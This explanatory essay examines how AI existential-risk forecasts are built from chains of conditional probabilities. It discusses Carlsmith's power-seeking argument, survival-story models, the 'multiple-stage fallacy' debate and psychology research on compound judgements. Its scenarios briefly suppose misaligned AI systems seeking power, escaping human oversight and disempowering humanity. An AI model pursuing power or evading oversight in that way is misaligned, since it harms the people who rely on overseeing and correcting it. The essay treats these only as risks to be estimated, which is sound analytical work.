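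In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith defended the premises one by one. He argued that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves enormous damage and the loss of human control, so stages 4 to 6 exclude very little, and that AI has to be advanced for the argument about power-seeking to apply at all. He thought the real gaps were futures where the incentives are weaker than he describes and futures where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. He did not believe that these accounted for anything close to half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, his total would be only about 10%, so omitted routes alone cannot explain why Soares's estimate is so much higher.

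### Safety as a state that people have to reach

Soares also objects to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe, so survival needs only one of them to fail. Soares thinks survival has demanding conditions of its own. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Somebody trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stresses that these aren't his own numbers.

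Carlsmith had already restated his argument in positive terms, but this doesn't answer the objection. His positive version uses the chance that the systems never become possible (35%), then the chance that there are no strong incentives if they do (20%), and so on. Each number is 100% minus the original one, so the answer has to be about 95%. The restatement may help readers who find it easier to doubt a catastrophe than to doubt survival, but it can't reveal a mistake in the original.

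Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three of Soares's conditions. For instance, it could survive with less than 20 years of preparation, or a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's example leaves out these routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's chain leaves out routes to catastrophe. Suppose humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives half the time when at least one fails. The chance of survival is then 22.5% + (0.5 × 77.5%), or about 61%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 39% rather than 77.5%.

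Lifland similarly thought Carlsmith's premises encourage people to picture one particular AI system and ask whether it will take over. He thought this leads them to underestimate how many companies and governments would all have to avoid deploying a system that disempowers humanity. He wanted forecasters to think instead about "win conditions", a term players of strategy board games use for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that means asking how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system.

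The number of developers can greatly affect the total risk. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the 5% comes entirely from a fact that affects them all, such as whether a standard safety technique works, the total is 5%. Most realistic cases are in between, because developers share techniques but differ in how careful they are.

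In reply, Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where no one deploys such systems, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought forecasting whether the future goes well would be too broad, because it would also cover the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid obvious catastrophes without asking which are best. This seems right, and it doesn't require different premises, because Stage 4 already covers enormous damage by "some" systems, whoever developed them. But a forecaster might mistakenly imagine only one developer when choosing the weight.

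### Multiplying the failures of survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
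- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the situation to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first heads. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is the chance that technical plateau fails, times the chance that cultural plateau fails given that technical plateau has failed, and so on through alignment and oversight. This is the chain rule again, and the conditioning prevents double counting when two stories could both be true.

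The paper calculates the result for five imaginary forecasters. Each number in the first four rows is the chance that the story in that row succeeds if the stories above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
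| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their numbers for each story differ by only a factor of nine. A forecaster who gives every story between 5% and 25% should get a probability of destruction between 32% and 81%. The paper gives 24% for the lower end, which is the result for five stories.

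Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because the strong optimist's confidence seems unjustified to them. In their supporting calculation, an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. The chance that alignment or oversight then succeeds must be more than 75% to keep the total risk below 5%.

The method asks about survival, but it isn't what Soares wanted. Its four stories are alternatives, and any one of them is enough, just as any one false premise is enough in Carlsmith's positive version. Soares wanted an argument in which several things must all go right. In *AI Survival Stories*, as in Carlsmith's report, the forecaster multiplies several probabilities of things going wrong, so moderate numbers again lead to a small total. (Whether this makes such arguments misleading is a question for the next section,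 on the multiple-stage fallacy.)

The conditions are also easy to overlook. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If alignment has failed, so have those methods. Suppose half of the promising methods depend on aligned AI and the other half work equally well without it. The moderate optimist's 50% for oversight then falls to 25%, and the total rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the total is 10.4%.

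Splitting the methods into equal parts is arbitrary, and Grossi himself notes that the principle behind it is controversial. His argument does show that 50% is probably too high for someone who arrived at it by thinking about oversight in general, which is the same mistake made by the forecasters who ignored the earlier stages in the hard-or-easy example. But it doesn't show a flaw in the formula, which already uses the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed.

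Grossi also points out that an attempt at a ban could affect the later stories even if it fails. Funding for AI research might disappear, and powerful AI might then arrive mainly by improving itself, when the available methods of control are out of date. "No ban" therefore covers both futures where nobody tried to impose one and futures where an attempt failed, and oversight may be less likely to work after a failed attempt. The right weight for oversight is an average over both kinds of future, so a forecaster who considers only one will get it wrong.

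### An upper bound and a lower bound

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that a list of ways humanity could be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk, because it may miss some, and that a list of ways humanity could survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. He proposes using both to find a range.

His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. No one system can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to take over the world. In this world, AI has not stopped improving, its goals are not aligned with ours, and people aren't overseeing it in any ordinary sense.

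If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, there is a catastrophe, so a catastrophe is at least as probable as all six premises being true. If each survival story guarantees survival, a catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so it is at most as probable as all of them failing. But these bounds hold only between one person's coherent credences. They don't limit what a better-informed person would believe, or even what the same person would believe after more thought.

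Suppose the moderate optimist lowers her estimate for each story to a 20% chance once the earlier ones have failed. Her probability of destruction is now 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%, far above her previous upper bound of 6.25%. A lower bound can fail in the same way. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's premises 70% gets about 12%, but if careful thought would have brought every number down to 50%, the product would be 1.6%. Both errors came from wrong component numbers rather than a missing route, and an error in a component can be much larger than the error from an incomplete list.

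It would also be a mistake to get a narrow range by taking the lower bound from one source and the upper bound from another, such as Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The moderate optimist is an invented character, and nothing suggests that Carlsmith would accept her numbers. The two totals also refer to different events. Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070 and includes any permanent disempowerment that ruins humanity's future. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and do not count cases where AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They would therefore count some of Carlsmith's catastrophes as survival, so his lower bound isn't a lower bound on the quantity they estimate.

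Dung's proposal is more useful as a test of one person's consistency. He notes that if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong. Someone who uses one definition of catastrophe throughout, and gives every survival story 50% and each of Carlsmith's premises 70%, has an upper bound of 6.25% and a lower bound of about 12%. Those ten numbers cannot all be her conditional credences. The test doesn't show which numbers to change, and passing it proves little, because a person can be consistently overconfident in both lists.

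The upper bound could also fail because a survival story might come true without humanity surviving. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually become more fragile until a shock brings down the whole system. Widespread use of fairly limited AI could weaken political, economic and military institutions in a similar way, and the damage might keep accumulating even if AI stopped improving. In that case, a technical plateau would not rule out a catastrophe, and the chance that all four stories fail would no longer be an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe.

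In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues partly solve this problem by definition. They say that if AI is powerful enough to cause human extinction over hundreds of years, it has not reached a technical plateau in their sense. That restores the logic but makes a technical plateau harder to reach, so a forecaster who gave it 50% without considering slow damage should lower that number. They also concede that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI before anyone builds powerful AI. If this happened in 2% of the futures that the moderate optimist counts as survival, it would add almost two percentage points to her 6.25%.

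They accept Dung's point in principle and are willing to include worlds with many AI systems as a fifth survival story. For the moderate optimist, a fifth story with a 50% chance halves the total risk to about 3.1%. For the pessimist, one with a 10% chance lowers it only from 65.6% to 59%. But they mainly discuss a version in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. Dung's example could work with no aligned systems, so it isn't clear that they have added the story he had in mind.

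They doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much, and compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to your party. If you consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you may have missed something, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because people have seen guests miss parties many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. A single short commentary also produced a fifth story that they were happy to add.

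### What an "everything else" branch can do

An obvious remedy for an incomplete list is to add a branch for everything that is not on it. Cappelen and colleagues mention this option and leave it to the reader. It does repair the logic. Let E be an existential catastrophe and let C be any description of how one might begin. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The two terms cannot overlap, and together they cover every case. Sienicki and Sienicki use this formula with C as a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI. The other term then includes futures where people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any such disaster. They point out that leaving out that term means assuming it is zero, but they do not suggest a number for it.

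A forecaster still has to give the new branch a weight. In Carlsmith's argument, "everything else" means a power-seeking catastrophe in a future where at least one premise is false. If the chance of a catastrophe in those futures is 1%, his total rises from 5.1% to 6.1%. A 5% chance raises it to 9.9%, and a 20% chance to 24%. Because so much of the probability lies in those futures, a small disagreement about them can change the total more than a large disagreement about stage 5.

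Dung explains that this weight is hard to choose because a survival story affects an estimate only if the forecaster has thought about it. If the extra branch contains, by definition, only what nobody has thought of, the forecaster has nothing to assess. The same problem can be hidden in an ordinary branch. A forecaster could define oversight broadly enough to include worlds where AI systems restrain one another, but a 50% estimate doesn't account for those worlds if the forecaster chose it while thinking only of human inspectors.

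In Grossi's example, the moderate optimist adds an unknown fifth story and gives it a 50% chance out of ignorance, which lowers her total from 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then discovers that the unknown part contains four separate stories and gives each of them 50%, her total falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for any particular number, or even a range.

She need not take the last step in his example. If she had a credence of 50% that something unlisted would save humanity, dividing it into four stories would not change it. Each of the four would have only about a 16% chance of success given that the ones before it had failed, and the total would stay at 3.1%. Discovering four promising stories might be a good reason to become more optimistic, but relabelling the unknown part is not. Someone whose total falls to 0.39% just because the unknown part now has four labels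 did not have a settled credence of 50%.

That still doesn't explain where the 50% came from. Grossi adds that nobody can know how unlisted stories depend on the listed ones. Whatever causes alignment and oversight to fail might also make an unknown rescue less likely, and then even a well-chosen overall weight would be too high.

A forecaster can shrink the "everything else" branch by describing more of what it contains. For example, a world of competing AI systems can get its own weight once the forecaster has described it in detail, and the weight of "everything else" should fall by the same amount. For this reason, Dung recommends considering many more concrete scenarios. Something will always be left out, and Grossi thinks the best anyone can do about that is to state the total conditionally. The moderate optimist would then report a 6.25% probability of destruction, conditional on nothing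 outside the four stories saving humanity.

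## Is multiplying many stages a fallacy?

Multiplying moderate numbers across many stages gives a small result whether the stages lead to catastrophe or to survival, and some critics think this makes the whole method misleading. Their complaint goes back to an August 2015 election forecast, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Silver argued that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6% for all six.

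By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the two that remained, his overall chance would be 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, used the forecast as an example of a general error, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". People commit the conjunction fallacy when they think two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, and he thought warnings against it were making long lists of stages too persuasive.

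He argues that people make three mistakes when they multiply many stages. They use unconditional probabilities, or try to assume the earlier stages happened but don't adjust their estimates enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look improbable.

Silver's forecast illustrates the charge about conditioning, though less neatly than the gap between 25% and 74% suggests. Yudkowsky allows that a low starting number may have been reasonable. With 74% for the last two stages, Silver could have kept his total by giving the first four about 38% each. If the first four stay at 50%, the total becomes 4.6%, about three times what he got. But the 74% came from traders who knew, by March, how Trump had passed the first four stages and how many delegates he had won. In 2015, Silver needed the average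 chance of passing the last two stages across all the ways Trump might pass the first four, including narrowly. That average was probably well above 25%, but it can't be calculated from the market price.

A rival diagnosis, from the Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, is that analysts struggled to accept the polls because they had committed themselves to "The Party Decides", a theory that looked to traditional signs of a strong candidate, such as fund-raising. Relying on that theory would lower all six weights at once, but it would also lower a forecast made in a single step. Silver's later articles suggest that his doubts did not depend on the six stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that he later put Trump's odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", and about six months after that conceded that "we basically got the Republican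 race wrong".

### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

Suppose an outcome requires four stages, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it. The outcome then has a 41% chance. An assessor who understands conditional probability but won't put any stage above 70% gets 24%. Splitting the same outcome into more stages makes her error worse, because the correct probability for each stage rises while hers stays capped at 70%.

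| Number of equal stages | Correct weight for each | Correct total | Total if no weight exceeds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 24% |
| 6 | 86% | 41% | 12% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 96% | 41% | 0.08% |

If her highest permitted weight is *c*, her total for *n* stages can't exceed *c*ⁿ. For any *c* below 1, *c*ⁿ approaches zero as *n* grows, though more slowly when *c* is higher. If *c* is 99%, her total is at most about 37% after a hundred stages and about 0.004% after a thousand.

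Correct conditioning often requires probabilities at or near 100%, which people tend to avoid. A commenter on the forum LessWrong imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The probability of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because after the first blue bean every later draw is certain to be blue. Someone who knows this but gives each later draw a probability of only 95% gets about 0.2%.

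Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster needed about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Anyone who proposed those figures without a market to support them would have been told that events people call 90% likely usually happen less often than that. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

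One commenter on his post was much more worried about overconfidence than underconfidence. But multiplying cautious weights can produce a very confident result. Silver gave each of six stages a weight of 50%, the most noncommittal value possible, and together they implied 98% confidence that Trump would lose.

The same reluctance can make a total too high, because someone who avoids extreme numbers avoids very low ones too. Suppose five of six stages are practically certain and the other has a 1% chance. The right total is about 1%, but an assessor who keeps every weight between 30% and 70% gets 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 5%.

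Carlsmith's six weights fall on both sides of 50%, so it isn't obvious which way such a bias would have moved his total. Suppose it pulled each weight toward 50% by making him give the square root of the correct odds, so that he gave 4 to 1 (80%) where he should have given 16 to 1 (94%). Correcting this changes his weights from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to about 78%, 94%, 31%, 78%, 31% and 99.7%. The product rises only from 5.1% to 5.3%, because the decreases in the two 40% weights nearly cancel the increases in the other four.

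A critic can still say that stage 5 deserves 95%, as Soares does. But Soares bases that figure on a view about how abruptly AI systems become dangerous, and the fact that people like moderate numbers doesn't support that view.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that he would be frozen after death and later revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman responded to the charges one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

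He wrote that he had conditioned his numbers and had explained this in a footnote. For instance, the weight for his cryonics organisation going out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He had also given a low probability to his brain being too expensive to simulate, since a civilisation that reached that stage would probably have cheap computers. He put physical revival, an alternative to scanning and simulation, below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and that before building the model he had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

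Kaufman conceded two points. His original model had so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he reduced in a later model. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave an example. By Kaufman's numbers, he had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would lower most of the later chances of failure. With about 30 probabilities in the model, nobody could find and adjust for every such explanation.

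His broader objection was that two examples cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. He pointed to companies that multiply the rates for each step on a website to estimate what share of visitors will become customers. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But the example supports multiplying the rates more than it supports using judgement to estimate them. A company can count how many of the people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so it can measure conditional rates without having to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

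Forecasting tournaments might provide better evidence about judgement. A participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft also described the method as common among better forecasters, though the longest chain he had used had four steps. He suggested that it works for geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and splitting the question makes their estimates lower and more accurate. This evidence consists of recollections rather than forecasting scores, and tournament questions resolve much sooner than Carlsmith's.

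Several people also objected to the name "multiple stage fallacy". It can mean that splitting a question into stages is a mistake, or only that people who do so often make certain mistakes. One LessWrong commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either at least one of the inputs is wrong or the product leaves out some of the ways the outcome could happen.

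### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith knew of this objection when he wrote his report, and he accepted that his final probability might depend too much on the number of premises. But he pointed out that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, or uses only two premises, may err in the other direction by forgetting how many separate things have to be true. He also noted that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

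Carlsmith's three-premise version gave 4.6%, slightly lower than his six-stage product. If a dislike of high numbers had lowered the six-stage product, the shorter version should have come out higher. The result is only weak evidence against that bias, because Carlsmith says he tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, and they may agree for that reason alone. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove biases, especially as he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better check would be to ask people who had never seen the longer list to assess the three premises.

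Rob Bensinger, who had raised the point about 95% confidence in a comment on Carlsmith's draft, guessed that the fallacy was the main methodological reason he and Carlsmith disagreed. Catastrophe looked to him like the default outcome, and he thought that a careful study of a true claim should not end in 94% confidence that it is false. He saw an obvious reply, which is that you can study an urn with balls of seventeen colours, including magenta, for years and still not expect to draw a magenta one.

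Carlsmith similarly replied that if Bob has been wrong in 99 predictions out of 100, you should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right. Carlsmith also predicted that people who rejected his total would mostly reject particular weights rather than the practice of multiplying them. That seems to have been largely correct. Lifland's 30%, from the same six premises, requires an average weight of about 82% instead of Carlsmith's 61%. Bensinger himself put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, assuming that the first AI to match top scientists in two unrelated fields is about as opaque as the models of 2020 and that nothing has upended the world order by then. Someone who believes this disagrees with Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, regardless of what either of them thinks about multiplication.

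Yudkowsky later applied the label directly to Carlsmith's 5%, in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He complained that it involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that stage 2 is a narrower claim, about strong incentives to build a specific kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter agreed that Carlsmith's report committed the fallacy, and would have put stage 2 at 90% or perhaps 95%. Raising stage 2 to 95% increases the total only to 6.1%, so if the fallacy made the total badly wrong, most of the error must be in other stages.

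### Which justifications hold up

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Aron T examined the usual reasons for calling the method a fallacy and concluded, with 75% confidence, that it does give systematically low answers. Aron T gave little weight to the objection that catastrophe could come by other routes, because most AI catastrophes would fit Carlsmith's premises anyway, as Carlsmith had argued. Stage 3 was a possible exception, since people might lose control of a large network of AI systems that are each aligned. Aron T had also seen people say several times that staged estimates have turned out too low in practice, but had found no good evidence for this.

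Aron T thinks people almost always underestimate the dependence between stages, even when they try to allow for it. This happens because one general belief can affect several weights. A person who expects AI to improve gradually may give low weights to both stage 3 and stage 5. When she supposes that stage 3 is true, she changes her mind about alignment but probably keeps her belief in gradual progress, even though that belief contributed to her wrong prediction about stage 3.

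To illustrate this, Aron T compared the weights that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to different stages and found that reviewers who gave one stage a high weight tended to give others high weights too. The post warns readers to put almost no trust in the result. Even with hundreds of reviewers, it would show only that people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about others. That correlation could appear even if every reviewer had conditioned each stage perfectly on the earlier ones.

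The post's other argument resembles Carlsmith's lottery example. If the early stages come true against your expectations, you should move toward the views of people who gave them high weights, even if you never learn what they knew. Aron T supports this with a theorem about idealised reasoners, whose trust in a simple source of statements approaches certainty as more of its statements prove correct. But the theorem covers only the long run, so it gives no number for stage 5 after just four stages have come true.

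Under the post, a commenter argued that any tiny total from six or more stages is at least 90% likely to be a severe underestimate. The commenter put the chance of not setting a weight too low at 90% for the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five, which multiply to 8%. Whether or not the commenter was joking, this argument also multiplies six moderate numbers to get a small total, so its objection applies to its own 8% figure.

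### A five-stage estimate and its critics

The most recent dispute concerns Matthew Adelstein's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, listed five things that might prevent this and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

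| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. He gave perhaps an 8% chance that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way.

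Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because his numbers were conditional. He also thought that people make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough. His argument is weaker where it relies on the number of steps alone. He wrote that even if each of the five steps had a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance of all five going wrong would be only 59%. But someone could get the same 59% for any claim, even a certain one, by dividing it into five parts and giving each part 90%.

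Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* and accused Adelstein of all three faults. He particularly criticized Adelstein's suggestion to take an outside view of each step, which means judging it by general experience instead of its details. Someone who knows little about any particular year might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival until then, which implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone in that time. Taking an outside view of each step can therefore make doom look likely if the steps lead toward survival.

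Harms's most specific objection concerns the two alignment stages. Adelstein's estimate for the better methods assumes that ordinary training has failed. Yet one of his reasons for optimism about these methods is that developers can direct AI systems' drives through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the behaviour they want, which was already part of ordinary training. Harms asks why the two stages are separate. Together they imply a 91% chance that alignment works by one method or the other. If Adelstein's reasons support only a single 70% chance, the total rises from 2.6% to 8.6%.

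Harms then divides a stage himself. He writes that for near-misses to save humanity, an AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Adelstein's own remark that five steps at 80% come to about one in three, and finds the 60% for this stage far too confident. He is partly joking at Adelstein's expense, but replacing the 60% with a third changes the total to 4.4%, and also merging the alignment stages at 70% changes it to 14.5%. Neither change requires any new fact about AI, and each side can choose to split or merge the stages that suit it.

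Harms recommends using only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. In this form, Adelstein's numbers imply a 97% chance that superintelligence, once built, doesn't lead to catastrophe through misalignment. He might stand by this, but his commitment is easier to see as one number than spread over four.

When Adelstein defended the estimate on the podcast Doom Debates, in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), the host, Liron Shapira, challenged it as a likely case of the fallacy. Shapira later wrote that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but could not pin down the problem with the stages as Harms did. Shapira has his own list of eleven claims, each of which would give people a reason to reject AI doom. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* puts probabilities on all eleven and gets a 42% chance of doom. That is sixteen times Adelstein's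 figure, even with more than twice as many stages, because the chance of getting past each claim averages about 92%. The lower figure in the title comes from then giving 60% of the weight to skilled forecasters' much lower estimates.

So the number of stages doesn't show whether an estimate is too low. A critic has to find a weight that is wrong, such as one supported by reasons that already failed at an earlier stage. Alternatively, the critic can get the author to estimate several stages together and compare the answer with the product. A mismatch would prove that the author's numbers are inconsistent, but the direct estimate could be the wrong one. For example, if Adelstein gave 70% for alignment as a whole, he might decide on reflection that 91% was right after all.

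To show that staged estimates are usually too low, someone would need to collect many of them and score them against direct forecasts of the same events. Kaufman asked for more examples in 2016, and seven years later Aron T still knew of no good evidence. Silver's forecast doesn't show this either, because Yudkowsky chose it after it had started to go wrong.

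## Do people's totals change when the same question is split differently?

Someone with coherent credences would reach the same total however the question was divided. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do this, and mostly they don't, although later studies found several of the effects to be smaller or less regular. The errors run in different directions, so not all of them support the complaint that staged estimates are too low.

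### Chains of events

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single chance event and a gamble on a series of such events. People judged the odds of a series to be too close to the odds of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

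For example, suppose 90% of the balls in an urn are red, and each ball is put back after it is drawn. The chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, but someone still thinking of the 90% will prefer that bet to a coin toss. If only 10% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing at least one red ball in seven draws is 52%, but someone thinking of the 10% will prefer the coin toss.

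This suggests that people who judge all six of Carlsmith's premises at once will give too high a number, and that multiplying separate estimates for each premise would correct this. Carlsmith made the same point in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. When people judge a list of alternative routes to catastrophe, they give too low a number, since only one of the routes has to happen.

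The conjunction fallacy is a more extreme form of the same mistake. In the best-known example, people read about an outspoken woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind with 1,032 participants and found the effect for Linda again, but probably not for a second character called James. A detailed story of an AI takeover may seem more likely than it should for the same reason, but the result for James is a reason not to assume this.

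In the urn example, we can tell which answer is wrong because the proportion of red balls is known and the rest is arithmetic. Carlsmith's 40% for stage 3 is itself a judgement, so multiplying it correctly doesn't guarantee a better answer than a direct guess.

### Lists of causes

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 such cars and estimate how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics saw a tree with three main branches missing.

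The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but people were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects, while splitting a cause's branch in two made that cause seem more important.

Both results matter for the "everything else" branch that some people add to AI risk estimates. A forecaster who sees a list of routes to catastrophe will probably give too little weight to the unlisted ones, which makes the estimated risk too low. If the list instead covers ways to survive, neglecting the unlisted ones makes it too high. Dividing "misuse of AI" into engineered plagues and cyberattacks may also raise its share without any new evidence.

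Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. For example, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Physicians at Stanford University made the same kind of error about a hypothetical emergency patient.

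The theory has a simple formula. Let s(H) be the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the strength of the evidence for the alternative A. Then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose a forecaster judges the evidence for an AI catastrophe to have a strength of 3 and the evidence against it a strength of 7. The judged probability is 3/10, or 30%. This answer can change without the forecaster learning anything new. If listing several routes to catastrophe raises the 3 to 5, the probability becomes 5/12, or about 42%. If listing several ways to avoid catastrophe raises the 7 to 10 instead, it becomes 3/13, or about 23%.

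A staged argument for catastrophe draws attention to every point at which people might prevent it, so by this reasoning it should lower estimates. Adelstein does this openly by listing five things that might save humanity. Checking that "yes" and "no" add up to 100% at each stage would not reveal the problem. Tversky and Koehler found that people's answers usually add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but exceed it when people judge three or more separately.

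They also found a smaller excess when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. That might be a reason to ask people how many of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe, although nobody can count those futures the way a mechanic can count cars.

Later experiments make the effect of a list harder to predict. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. For others, the question named an example first, either typical ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or untypical ("horses or some other types of pets").

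Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was almost the same without an example (56.2) as with a typical one (57.3). With an untypical example it fell to 44.6, although each question covered at least as much as before. Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that the increase predicted by support theory is not robust. They noted that two of the theory's supporters had predicted it in three experiments and found it in only two. So a list of routes to AI catastrophe could lower people's estimates if it started with a far-fetched one.

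Another recent finding, the Unlikelihood Effect, is that people judge an outcome less likely once they have seen the probability of each route to it. Adding up those probabilities should not lower their estimate. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. The researchers suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers. An average can therefore suggest a general bias even when most people do not share it.

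### Yes-or-no questions

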